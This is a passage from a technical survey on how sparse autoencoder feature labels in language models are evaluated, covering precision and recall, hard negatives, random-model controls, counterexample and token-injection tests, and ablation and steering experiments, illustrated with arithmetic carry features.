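Feldhus and Kopf find that rating schemes also cover how readable a label is, whether a feature seems to have one meaning or several, and whether the feature's effect on the model's output matches the label. They note that human evaluation is less common in mechanistic interpretability than in related fields, partly because it is slow and the right answer is often ambiguous.

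A useful rubric gives raters definite options and includes cases with known answers. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) showed raters several of a feature's firing examples and one new text, which they rated as "indistinguishable" from the examples, "closely related", "weakly related" or "unrelated". Some new texts were real firing examples, and others were written for a different feature. Raters put 96% of the real examples in the top two categories and all of the mismatched texts in the bottom two, which is good evidence that they understood the task.

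The order in which raters see the label and the examples can also affect their judgements. Kim and colleagues had three experts assess features with their DECODE system. One expert read the machine-written labels before the examples and later reversed three judgements. The other two looked for a pattern in the examples first and did not have this problem. With only three experts, this result is only suggestive, but asking raters to write their own description before they see the label takes little effort.

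### Precision, recall and rare features

A feature and its label can disagree in two ways. The feature may fire on tokens that do not fit the label, or stay silent on tokens that do. Precision measures the first problem and recall the second:

$$\text{precision} = P(\text{token fits label} \mid \text{feature fires})$$

$$\text{recall} = P(\text{feature fires} \mid \text{token fits label})$$

Some papers treat the label as the detector and the feature's firing as the thing to detect, which swaps the two names.

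Suppose a feature fires on one token in 10,000, and its label fits every firing token plus one in 1,000 of the others. In a million tokens, the feature fires on 100, and the label fits those 100 and about 1,000 others. Recall is 100%, but precision is only about 9%, because about 9% of the tokens the label fits are real firings. In a balanced test, with as many firing tokens as silent ones, a scorer applying this label correctly would get all the firing tokens and 99.9% of the silent ones right, for an accuracy of 99.95%.

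More generally, let π be the share of all tokens on which the feature fires, *h* the share of firing tokens that fit the label, and *a* the share of silent tokens that fit it. Then

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{h + (1-a)}{2} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi)a}$$

Only recall depends on how rare the feature is. To reach 50% recall in the example, the label could fit at most about one silent token in 10,000. Typical tests are far too small to detect errors at that rate. *Sparse Transformer* used ten silent passages per neuron. If a label wrongly fitted one silent passage in 1,000, a test of that size would have about a 1% chance of including such a passage.

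A larger random sample would help, but it is more efficient to choose silent examples that resemble the firing ones. Researchers call these hard negatives. Imagine a feature that fires on the equals sign of every sum with a carry. A detection test has ten such sums and ten silent passages, and the scorer applies each label perfectly:

| Label | Silent passages are web text without numbers | Silent passages are sums without a carry |
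|---|---|---|
| Sums with a carry | 100% | 100% |
| Sums | 100% | 50% |
| Text with numbers | 100% | 50% |

The three labels score equally when the negatives are ordinary web text, but the two broad labels do no better than guessing when the negatives are sums such as "24 + 35 =". Hard negatives over-represent difficult cases, so accuracy on them does not estimate accuracy on ordinary text. Measuring recall requires a sample of text that fits the label, chosen without regard to whether the feature fires.

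In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) collected such text to audit GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They picked 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had scored at least 0.8. To measure recall, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put each one in a sentence. To measure precision, they searched a large corpus for text on which each neuron fired and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether that text fitted the label.

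By the definitions above, average recall was 0.64 and average precision was 0.50. (The paper swaps the two names.) One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Among these high-scoring labels, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, so it did not help identify the more accurate labels.

The original scores came from only ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang, Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "years 2000 and 2001". If "2001" occurs in one passage in 1,000, the five random passages will include it about 0.5% of the time. In nearly every other case, the faulty label can get a perfect score. The audit concerns an old model's neurons, so its figures are weak evidence about current autoencoders.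 The problem with using random text on which a feature does not fire still applies, since van der Ben and colleagues and Kim and colleagues used such text for detection in 2026.

### Cases a feature misses

Low recall can mean that the label is too broad or that the feature has gaps. Tian and colleagues tried to isolate the gaps by leaving labels out of the test. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 snippets that activated a feature, ten of them top-activating, and had it write ten similar texts. A feature's sensitivity, their term for recall, was the share of the new texts that activated it. In early trials, adding a machine-written label to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were sometimes too general.

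The main test began with 10,000 of the roughly one million features in an autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2B. It kept the 2,061 features that had at least 15 examples in two million tokens and still fired on at least 90% of those examples after they were shortened. Most of these features had high sensitivity, but some with good detection scores did not. Of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on detection, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

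Ten texts give only a rough estimate. If the texts were independent, a feature that fires on 80% of similar texts would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, so chance could explain some of the 82 but almost none of the 23. Poor writing is also unlikely to explain the low scores, because raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, close to the 83% for real examples.

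Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in autoencoders with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. The true figures may be lower, because the filter removed rare features and those that need a long context. The filter excluded 79% of the features in the million-feature autoencoders.

One cause of these gaps is feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, trace to the penalty for using many features. Suppose the model stores "starts with S" along a direction **p** and "is the word 'short'" along a perpendicular direction **c**, both of length one. At the word "short", its vector contains **p** + **c**. An autoencoder can represent this in two ways:

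- Two features fire, one along **p** and one along **c**, each with an activation of 1. The L1 penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2.
- One feature fires along the combined direction (**p** + **c**)/√2, with an activation of √2. The penalty is proportional to about 1.41.

Both encodings reproduce the vector exactly, but the second has a smaller sparsity penalty. This is also true under an L0 penalty, because the second has one active feature instead of two. Training therefore favours an S feature that fires on most words beginning with S but stays at zero on "short".

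Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside a broader one, the autoencoder learned not to activate the broader feature whenever the narrower one was present.

They found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 in one autoencoder fired on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", where feature 1085 fired instead. Feature 1085's direction aligned with "starts with S" only about a fifth as closely as feature 6510's did, but its activation was about five times as large, so it supplied a similar amount of that information. Ablating feature 1085 made the model much worse at naming the first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, ablation had no significant effect.

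To measure how common this was, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the first letter from the model's vectors, and calculated

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed cases}}{\text{cases the probe classifies correctly}}$$

A case counted as absorbed if the probe identified the letter, none of the features for that letter activated, and a single other feature aligned with the probe had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. This definition misses cases in which absorption is spread across several features, so the rate is probably an underestimate. Absorption still appeared in every autoencoder tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. Letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in the sparsest autoencoders, and the reverse in the least sparse.

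Carry features can have the same problem. Adding 9 and 9 always produces a carry, so an autoencoder with a feature for "9 + 9" could add the carry direction to that feature and leave the general carry feature inactive on that pair. The general feature's top examples would all involve carries and wouldn't reveal the gap, but testing all 45 pairs of digits that sum to ten or more would.

In TopK autoencoders, a feature can also miss cases because its activation falls just below the cutoff. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked whether features that fired on the original still fired. As *K* rose from 32 to 128, the rarer features' average score on this test fell from 0.645 to 0.497, while the number of features in the autoencoder made almost no difference. Paraphrasing eliminated 94.1% of the firings closest to the cutoff,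 but only 0.6% of those farthest from it.

This conflicts with Tian and colleagues' results, in which sensitivity fell with width and rose with the number of active features. The two studies used different kinds of new text, very different widths, and different definitions of rarity. The "rare" features in the TopK study fired on 0.5–5% of vectors, which would make them fairly common in a large autoencoder.

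### The random-model control

A label can predict when a feature fires without revealing anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with randomized weights in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, the labels scored about as well as those for the trained models, and the autoencoders reconstructed the vectors about as accurately.

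A likely reason is that even a random network gives different words different vectors, so an autoencoder can find a feature that fires on the word "carry", for which "the word 'carry'" is an accurate label. This would fit the single-token features that Bricken and colleagues found in their model with shuffled weights. They noticed the difference by reading the examples. An average label score can miss it because it counts a simple word detector as much as a feature for a step in a calculation.

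The scores are meant to grade labels, and the labels for the random models may well be correct. But a high score then cannot support the claim that the model has learned the labelled concept. Heap and colleagues call the scores useful but insufficient, and recommend routine comparisons with random models and measures of how abstract features are. Later work has made such comparisons, including *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tests whether autoencoders beat random baselines. Huang, Jiang and colleagues cite such checks as a reason not to infer coherent features from accurate reconstruction.

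A randomised copy of the model is an easy control to apply to arithmetic features. A feature for the token "47" could appear in the copy because it depends only on that token, but a carry feature has to combine two numbers. If an autoencoder trained on the copy produces a carry feature with similar precision and recall, the original carry feature is poor evidence that training taught the model to carry.

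### Explainers that use activation feedback

Newer explainers test their labels against the feature before accepting them. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-5 to read ten top-activating examples and propose four labels. GPT-5 then writes a text to test each label, receives the feature's activation on that text, and accepts, rejects or revises the label. This repeats until GPT-5 has decided on every label or reached a round limit. A feature with several meanings can keep more than one label.

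Neuronpedia labelled one transcoder feature in Qwen3-4B "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the label to the ending of "can't". The feature had good precision but poor recall for the original label, which the top examples alone could not have shown.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on 120 features from three models. SAGE had higher generation scores at all twelve model layers tested, with the largest difference being 0.67 against 0.12 for Neuronpedia. Its scores for predicting activations on held-out text ranged from 0.65 to 0.83, against 0.52 to 0.70 for Neuronpedia. The larger gain in generation is partly expected because SAGE selects labels by generating text and checking whether the feature fires.

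*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of feedback to train an explainer. The explainer receives the feature's direction as an input and first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. It then proposes several labels for each new feature, and another model writes texts to fit each label. A label's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. Training teaches the explainer to prefer the best label to a plausible one that scored lower. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the trained explainer's generation score was 46%, compared with 40% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 39% for labels by GPT-5. It also led on most of the other measures.

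Scoring a label by its single best text rewards labels that list many possible triggers. One of the new labels mentions the Dart programming language, its core library, a particular file, the "Zone" class, and "async" and "Future". The text written for it includes nearly all of these and activates the feature strongly, so the score doesn't show which one the feature responds to. An explainer trained this way on arithmetic could learn to write "carrying, large digits and the end of a sum", which mixes a concept with its confounds.

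SAEExplainer is one of several methods that translate activations directly into text. Activation Oracles, for example, are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They need no corpus of examples, so a narrow corpus cannot mislead them as it misled people labelling BERT's neurons. They can also describe a single vector, such as the one at the equals sign of "47 + 38 =", without first splitting it into features. Their answers still need testing, because in He and colleagues' comparison their labels had lower generation scores than Neuronpedia's default labels in all six settings. However, Activation Oracles were designed for broader questions than naming features.

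### Where labelling fails

A poor score can be the explainer's fault or the autoencoder's, and the remedies differ. Kim and colleagues built DECODE to tell these apart. For each of 16,384 features in Gemma 2 9B, it displays examples, labels from three explainers and three scores per label. Three experts used it to sort features into five categories:

- **Well explained:** the labels describe the pattern in the examples.
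- **Missed syntax:** the labels omit a shared surface pattern, such as a word ending.
- **Missed context:** the labels omit a shared topic, tone or setting.
- **Noisy activation:** the examples have no coherent pattern.
- **Incoherent splitting:** two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary.

Each expert assigned final categories to 85 to 106 features by hand, and a classifier used those judgements to categorise the rest. By this estimate, 45–51% of features were well explained, 43–46% were noisy, and only 5–9% had labels that missed syntax or context. If these figures are right, better explainers would fix a small share of the failures, and most of the others would require a better autoencoder.

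Incoherent splitting was rare, affecting at most 57 features, but it can be impossible to see from a feature's own examples. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activated a second feature. Both features seemed well labelled until an expert compared them.

The overall proportions are less certain than the hand-made judgements. Kim and colleagues checked the results against 233 features that one of them had categorised with help from Claude Opus 4.8. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in every category, the experts' own judgements scored 0.60–0.65 and the classifier's extensions of them scored 0.23–0.29. All three experts agreed that noisy activation was the main failure, but some features in that category may still have a pattern in the model's output that the examples would not show.

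Automatic scores were a particularly poor way to detect noisy features. A version of the procedure that used only score thresholds identified 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and classed 58% of them as well explained.

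## Testing a label with counterexamples

When two labels fit a feature's examples equally well, a counterexample can separate them, because one label predicts that the feature will fire on it and the other predicts that it won't. For a supposed carry feature that may only detect the word "carry", the useful inputs contain either the word or a carry, but not both:

| | A carry takes place | No carry takes place |
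|---|---|---|
| The word "carry" appears | "7 + 8 = 15, carry the 1" | "carry the shopping home" |
| The word does not appear | "46 + 25 =" | "24 + 35 =" |

Top-activating examples contain both the concept (an arithmetic carry) and the cue (the word "carry"), while most text where the feature doesn't fire contains neither, so these examples can't show which of the two the feature responds to. If the feature fires on "carry the shopping home", that is a false positive for the carry label, because the cue is present without the concept. If it stays at zero throughout "46 + 25 =", that is a false negative, because the sum requires a carry even though the word doesn't appear. A label needs both tests, since a feature that fires on every sum would pass the second and a feature that fires only on "9 + 9" would pass the first.

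### Choosing candidate reasoning features

Ma and colleagues ran both tests on features that supposedly represent reasoning. Researchers usually find such features by comparing activations on text that contains written-out reasoning and text that doesn't. A feature that detects a stock phrase such as "First, I need to" could do well in this comparison.

The study covers 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, reasoning dataset and ranking method. The 14 main ones use two Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to reason. One dataset contains solutions to 1,000 hard mathematics problems, and the other contains reasoning about questions from many fields. For comparison, the researchers used general text from a public corpus called the Pile. They took 1,000 texts of at most 64 tokens from each source, recorded each feature's highest activation in each text,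 and calculated Cohen's *d*:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

The numerator is the difference between the feature's average activations on the two kinds of text, and *s* is the pooled standard deviation of the activations. The 100 features with the highest *d* became the candidates for that configuration.

Even these candidates were fairly weak detectors of reasoning. Their average *d* ranged from 0.68 to 1.04. For one Gemma layer, the researchers also ranked features by AUC, and the top 100 averaged 0.67, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

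### Token injection

Token injection tests for false positives by adding a feature's favourite tokens to text that contains no reasoning. For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short sequences with the highest average activation in the reasoning texts. They then tried eight ways of inserting them. Some put three tokens at the start of a text, scattered them through it or swapped them for existing words. Others inserted sequences of two or three tokens, or kept the words that usually come before a token. Each test compared 500 original texts with 500 altered ones, again using Cohen's *d*, and the largest of the eight effects determined the feature's class. Adding up the 14 main configurations gives these totals:

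| Class | Effect of injection | Share of 1,400 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | *d* of 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | *d* from 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | *d* from 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | *d* below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 26% |

The share of candidates that fell into one of the three token-driven classes ranged from 45% to 90% across configurations. In the other eight configurations, which used older models or other ranking methods, it ranged from 43% to 96%.

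These ranges include small effects. The share of large effects was 23–66% in the main configurations but only 1–8% in the two Gemma 2 models, so calling most of the Gemma 2 candidates word detectors on this evidence would be an exaggeration.

Injection also did not fully reproduce the effect of real reasoning text. In one Gemma 3 layer, it raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 found on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so the close match in averages is due in large part to the highest activations.

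### Falsification guided by a language model

A feature may respond to a pattern that three inserted tokens can't recreate, such as a style of sentence. For the context-dependent candidates, Ma and colleagues therefore had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write whole passages as counterexamples. They tested up to 20 features per configuration:

1. Gemini reads the feature's top tokens and several strongly activating passages, with the activation at each token, and proposes what the feature detects.
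2. It writes five texts that contain this pattern but no reasoning. It also paraphrases the feature's top reasoning passages five times, keeping the meaning and changing the wording.
3. The researchers run all ten texts through the model and record the feature's highest activation in each.
4. The process repeats for up to ten rounds and stops early once it has three successful counterexamples of each kind.
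5. Gemini reviews the evidence, writes a final interpretation and classifies the feature as a genuine reasoning feature or a confound.

Success depends on a threshold. If *A* is the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts, then

$$\tau = 0.5A, \qquad \text{false positive: } f > \tau, \qquad \text{false negative: } f < 0.1\tau$$

where *f* is the highest activation in the new text. For a feature with a maximum of 100, a false positive has to exceed 50 and a false negative has to stay below 5. Anything in between counts as neither, so small changes in activation cannot decide the result.

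A feature counted as genuine only if it fired reliably on reasoning, activated weakly on text that merely contained the usual phrases, and stayed active when the wording changed. None of the 248 features analysed in the main configurations passed, nor did any of the 126 analysed in the other configurations. Gemini classed 236 of the 248 as confounds with high confidence.

Feature 4010 in Gemma-3-4B-Instruct appears to detect the phrase "First, I need to". Its top passages might suggest the label "simple arithmetic" because they solve word problems about marbles, cookies and stamps, but these solutions also open with that phrase. The feature fired just as strongly on a text that begins "First, I need to wipe the table", and it did not fire on a paraphrase that adds Olivia's 7 marbles to the 2 she found and gets 9.

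### A passage about borrowing

Feature 14138, from the same layer, is harder to label. One of its three printed top examples defines "borrowing" in subtraction, the counterpart of a carry in addition. Another describes collecting text for a language-processing system, and the third is about sharing toys among three siblings. These last two make "borrowing" a less plausible label than it might seem to someone who was looking for arithmetic features and read only the subtraction example.

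Gemini proposed that the feature responds to vocabulary from word problems and technical descriptions, such as "eggs", "sharing" and "interface". It used these words in passages about a recipe, a garden and a new computer, and all three passed the false-positive threshold. The garden passage describes birds, eggs and a stone path but no subtraction, so it is evidence against both the "borrowing" and "reasoning" labels. The three printed false negatives paraphrase the passages about toys and language processing, not the one about borrowing, so they do not show whether the feature would fire on borrowing described in other words.

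The feature could instead be responding to emphasised words, with the vocabulary playing little or no part. Gemini did not propose this explanation, but the same texts fit it. All three false positives have asterisks around words for emphasis. So do two of the feature's top examples, and the third has "borrowing" in quotation marks. The printed parts of the false negatives contain no such emphasis. Running the garden passage again without its asterisks would help to settle this. The counterexamples are good evidence against "borrowing" and "reasoning", but they do not establish the replacement label because they introduced a new confound.

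Feature 444 offers a better test of borrowing. One of its top examples sets up 100 − 27 and begins with the ones column. Gemini paraphrased this example as a subtraction in which "I need to borrow" because of the zeros, but the feature's activation stayed below the false-negative threshold. So neither borrowing nor the word "borrow" is enough to activate this feature.

### Why sparsity could favour cues

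Ma and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder's sparsity penalty makes it easier to keep a cue than the reasoning that accompanies it. Their theorem describes a simplified vector with two parts:

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

The first part is a stable cue, such as the word "wait", with strength *a* along a fixed direction **v**₁. The second is content that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It has strength *b*, and **g** is a random vector that spreads evenly over *k* − 1 other directions and has an average squared length of 1. All *k* directions are perpendicular, and the autoencoder already has a feature for each of them. It chooses the activations **z** that minimise

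$$\|\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{W}\mathbf{z}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

where the columns of **W** are the *k* directions. Because they are perpendicular, the best activation for each feature can be found separately. It is the amount of **h** along that direction, moved towards zero by λ/2, or exactly zero if the amount is smaller than λ/2. The cue's activation is therefore *a* − λ/2 as long as the cue is strong enough. The varied content has a typical amount of only *b*/√(*k* − 1) along each direction, which falls below λ/2 when *k* is large. The theorem limits how much of this content survives on average:

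$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\right] \leq b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

For example, let *a* and *b* both be 1 and λ be 0.2. The cue's activation is 0.9 however many other directions there are. If the content spreads over 100 directions, the limit is 48% of the content's original squared length. With 900 directions, it is 0.3%.

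TopK autoencoders have a similar limit because they can keep only *K* features. With *K* = 32 and content spread over 10,000 directions, they recover at most about 7% of that content on average.

The theorem leaves out how autoencoders are trained, and real autoencoders have many more features than there are perpendicular directions. Its most important assumption is that the content spreads thinly over every direction, whereas sparse autoencoders are designed for cases where any one text uses only a few. If the content in the example lay along four of the 900 directions, with an amount of 0.5 on each, all four features would fire at 0.4 and recover 64% of it. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as a motivation for their experiments, and it serves that purpose well, but it does not show that reasoning in real models has this form.

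The theorem also gives little reason to think carry features are impossible, because it doesn't require **v**₁ to represent a word. If a model stores "there is a carry" along one fixed direction, the carry is a stable, one-dimensional signal, and the penalty would preserve it as readily as a signal for the word "carry".

### What the negative result covers

Whether a counterexample succeeds can depend on what counts as reasoning. One of Gemini's "non-reasoning" texts works out whether a car's tyres need air by looking up the recommended pressure and finding the tyre that looks low, which many people would call practical reasoning. Some paraphrases also remove content along with the wording. One replaces a plan for answering a question about AI ethics with a plain statement that the main risks lie in data collection, so a feature that represents planning could reasonably not activate on the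 paraphrase. Arithmetic largely avoids this problem because a program can check whether a sum has a carry.

The dispute is harder to resolve because, although the activations are measurements, Gemini wrote the counterexamples, judged whether they contained reasoning and made the final classification. The study also didn't test a feature with a well-supported label as a positive control. If the Golden Gate Bridge feature also failed, the procedure would be too strict to be very informative about reasoning features in particular.

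A concept can also be spread across several features. Suppose ten features each fire on carries from a different group of digit pairs. Each would fail a false-negative test for "carry", although together they would cover every case. Ma and colleagues accept that this could happen, and that one feature might combine a cue with part of the reasoning. When Cheng and colleagues suppressed features they associated with reasoning, the model also became much worse at writing formal mathematics, which gives some support for such mixing. They conclude that the same features encode both, though general damage to the model could produce a similar result. In either case, "reasoning" would be the wrong label for the single feature. Researchers who suspect that a concept is spread out can run the same counterexamples on a group of features and test whether their combined activations track the concept.

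The selection method may have made the candidates more likely to fail. Solutions differ from general web text in tone, topic and format, so ranking features by this contrast favours those that respond to any of these differences. Cutting texts to 64 tokens may add to the problem by giving more weight to the planning phrases that open a solution. The other ranking methods don't address this, because they use the same two kinds of text. For the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features from the mathematics dataset were also in the top 100 from the general one, which suggests that the contrast selected for something narrower than reasoning.

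The fairest conclusion is that this common way of finding reasoning features produced none that passed. That is a serious problem for studies that label features from the contrast alone. It is much weaker evidence about features chosen in other ways, such as by comparing identically worded sums with and without a carry. Steering three of the candidates also did not improve the model's accuracy, though Ma and colleagues treat this as supplementary evidence.

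### Features of longer passages

One response is to stop encoding tokens separately, since a single token's vector may mostly represent the token itself. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one set of activations for each step of a solution. The encoder takes the step and everything before it as input. The decoder also receives the earlier text, so the features only have to encode what is new in the step. For example, if a step copies a number from the line above, the features can indicate which number to copy without storing its value.

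A classifier using these features identified correct steps in grade-school problems 79–81% of the time, compared with 74% for token-level features combined over the step and 70% for always guessing the more common answer. On harder problems, the token-level features did slightly better, at 87% compared with 83–86%. These figures measure how well the features predict correctness together, so they do not support a label for any one feature.

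To label each feature, Yang and colleagues searched for text patterns that predict when it fires, then had Gemini summarise the patterns in three to six words. On the grade-school problems, the patterns had a precision of 79% and a recall of 80%. One would expect similar scores from features that detect stock phrases, and the study did not test the labels with counterexamples. The encoder and decoder are copies of a small language model that were trained further, so their features may differ from the original model's.

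Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, tested directly whether features respond to cue words. They averaged the model's vectors over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and trained an autoencoder on the averages. For each of five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking, they chose one feature and an activation cutoff before testing on new passages. Some rewritten passages kept the reasoning without its usual words ("The route is blocked; let's return and try another"), and others kept the words without the reasoning ("Please wait by the entrance").

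The feature from the best chunk-level autoencoder detected 66% of backtracking passages after the cue words were removed, while the features from two token-level autoencoders each detected under 5%. This suggests that a single feature can track a kind of reasoning across different wordings. Because the feature and cutoff were fixed in advance, the test also gives a success rate, which is more informative than a few counterexamples found by searching.

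The overall results are more modest. Wang and colleagues average two figures, the share of cue-free passages on which a feature correctly fires and the share of cue-only passages on which it correctly does not. Three versions of one chunk-level design scored 59–64%, and the token-level autoencoders scored 26% and 47%. A feature that never fired would score 50%, because it would be wrong on every cue-free passage and right on every cue-only one.

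Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, go further and average over a whole conversation turn. In ratings by a language model, the resulting features described a turn's general characteristics more completely than token-level features did. But even a chunk of 32 tokens could hold several complete sums, and its average would not show which sum or column had the carry. Larger units suit labels such as "checking the answer" better than labels for single steps of a calculation.

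### Searching for close negatives and stronger inputs

Researchers can also look for counterexamples in existing text. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) uses a similarity measure to find hard negatives, which it calls close negatives. It also divides a label into components, so that the label can describe a feature with several meanings, and revises the label repeatedly by exploring a tree of alternatives.

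Neither close negatives nor a language model's guesses are likely to find a trigger that nobody has thought of. An optimiser can search for one using the model's own calculations. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, tested several such methods on 205 features from autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The main method starts with a text of *n* tokens and repeatedly swaps tokens to increase

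$$f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i$$

where *f*(*t*) is the feature's activation on text *t*, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the language model gives to token *i*. The second term favours fluent text, and λ sets its weight. Gradients, which estimate how a small change would affect the activation, indicate which swaps are worth trying. In two improved versions, another language model periodically rewrites the text to make it more natural, which allows changes to several tokens at once.

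For about 95% of features, the three versions found texts within a set range of fluency that activated the feature more strongly than its top-activating examples did. GPT-4o did this for only 17%, even though it was given the examples and Neuronpedia's label. A feature can therefore usually fire more strongly than it does on its listed examples, even in fairly fluent text.

Some of the texts that activated a feature more strongly also changed what it seemed to mean. One feature's examples suggested recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more. Another had a misleading label on Neuronpedia and mostly fired on the number "1". GPT-4o followed the label and did not activate the feature strongly, but the optimised texts did. It would be similarly easy to mislabel a detector for "1" as a carry feature, because "carry the 1" could be among its top-activating examples.

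An optimised text can activate a feature for reasons that rarely arise in ordinary writing. In a related task, an optimiser had to make "rash" a more likely description of a healthcare plan, and did so by mentioning shingles, which brought in the word's medical meaning. Graham and colleagues inspected their results by hand to separate such tricks from informative results. It is safer to use optimised texts as a source of hypotheses and test those on simpler inputs. If a search for a carry feature's strongest input produced a row of 1s, the next step would be to compare sums with and without a carry while keeping the number of 1s the same.

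## Testing a label by changing the feature's activation

New inputs can show what a feature's activation depends on, but not whether the model uses that activation. To find out, researchers keep the input the same, change the activation while the model runs, and measure how the output changes.

### Ablation, steering and swapping

Let **x** be the model's vector at one token, *f* the feature's activation there and **d** the feature's direction in the decoder. Each intervention replaces **x** with a new vector **x**′, and the remaining layers then run as usual:

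$$\text{ablation:}\quad \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - f\,\mathbf{d}$$

$$\text{steering:}\quad \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

$$\text{swapping:}\quad \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (f^{*} - f)\,\mathbf{d}$$

Here α is the strength of the steering, and *f*\* is the activation of the same feature on a second input. If a feature tells the model to carry from the units to the tens, it should produce particular wrong answers:

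| Intervention | Sum | Usual answer | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the feature | 47 + 38 | 85 | 75 |
| Steer with the feature | 24 + 35 | 59 | 69 |
| Swap in its value from 47 + 38 | 47 + 31 | 78 | 88 |

The swap gives the most specific prediction. Moving only the carry into 47 + 31 would leave the units digit at 8 and raise the tens digit from 7 to 8, giving 88, which is not the correct answer to either sum. If the model answers 85, the answer to the other sum, the swap probably transferred more than the carry, such as the second number or the whole result.

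A real effect can be too small to change the answer, so researchers often compare logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. If the label is correct, ablating the feature on 47 + 38 should raise the logit of 75 relative to that of 85. By itself, a fall in the logit of 85 could just mean that the intervention damaged the model.

### Controls

Removing almost any active feature changes the output a little, so researchers also intervene on other features that are about equally active as a baseline. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ablated features tied to a single word or number and measured the change in that token's logit. The control for each was a random feature from the same autoencoder whose average activation, when it fired, was within a factor of two. The token's logit fell significantly more than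 in the controls in 178 of the 208 layers tested. Features for numbers and digits had an average effect of −0.52, compared with −0.06 for ordinary nouns.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) also required the control feature to fire at the same token as the feature being tested. For a carry feature, this would mean ablating another feature active at the same equals sign.

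Matched tasks that use the same numbers without adding them, such as copying 47 and 38 or choosing the larger, help show how specific the effect of ablation is. If ablation also ruins performance on these tasks, the feature probably contains information about the numbers themselves. Sums without a carry are of little use for this test because a good carry feature is already at zero on them.

### Unnatural strengths

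Steering can push a vector far outside the range that the model normally produces, so it needs several strengths. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, steered a small Qwen model with features that had become more active during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers. These features fired mainly on formatting, such as breaks between steps, and on arithmetic operators. The reward required a correct answer in a set format, so the researchers measured correctness and format separately:

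| Model | Correct and in the format | Correct in any format | Used the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Steered at strength 5 | 7.5% | 25.0% | 31.7% |
| Steered at strength 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Steered at strength 15 | 11.7% | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Steered at strength 20 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

At strength 10, steering roughly matched the trained model, mostly because more answers were in the required format. At strength 20, the model could barely answer. Du and colleagues had earlier used only large strengths and ignored the format, so they wrongly concluded that steering was ineffective or harmful.

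### Redundancy and missing information

Ablation can fail to change the answer even when the model uses the feature, because other features may supply the same information. Cho and colleagues tested for this redundancy by checking whether, after ablation, the token kept a similar rank among the model's predictions as read from the same layer. It did for 96–98% of features in the LlamaScope autoencoders, compared with 62–71% in most of the Gemma configurations. The LlamaScope autoencoders were trained on Llama-based models, so the difference may come partly from the models.

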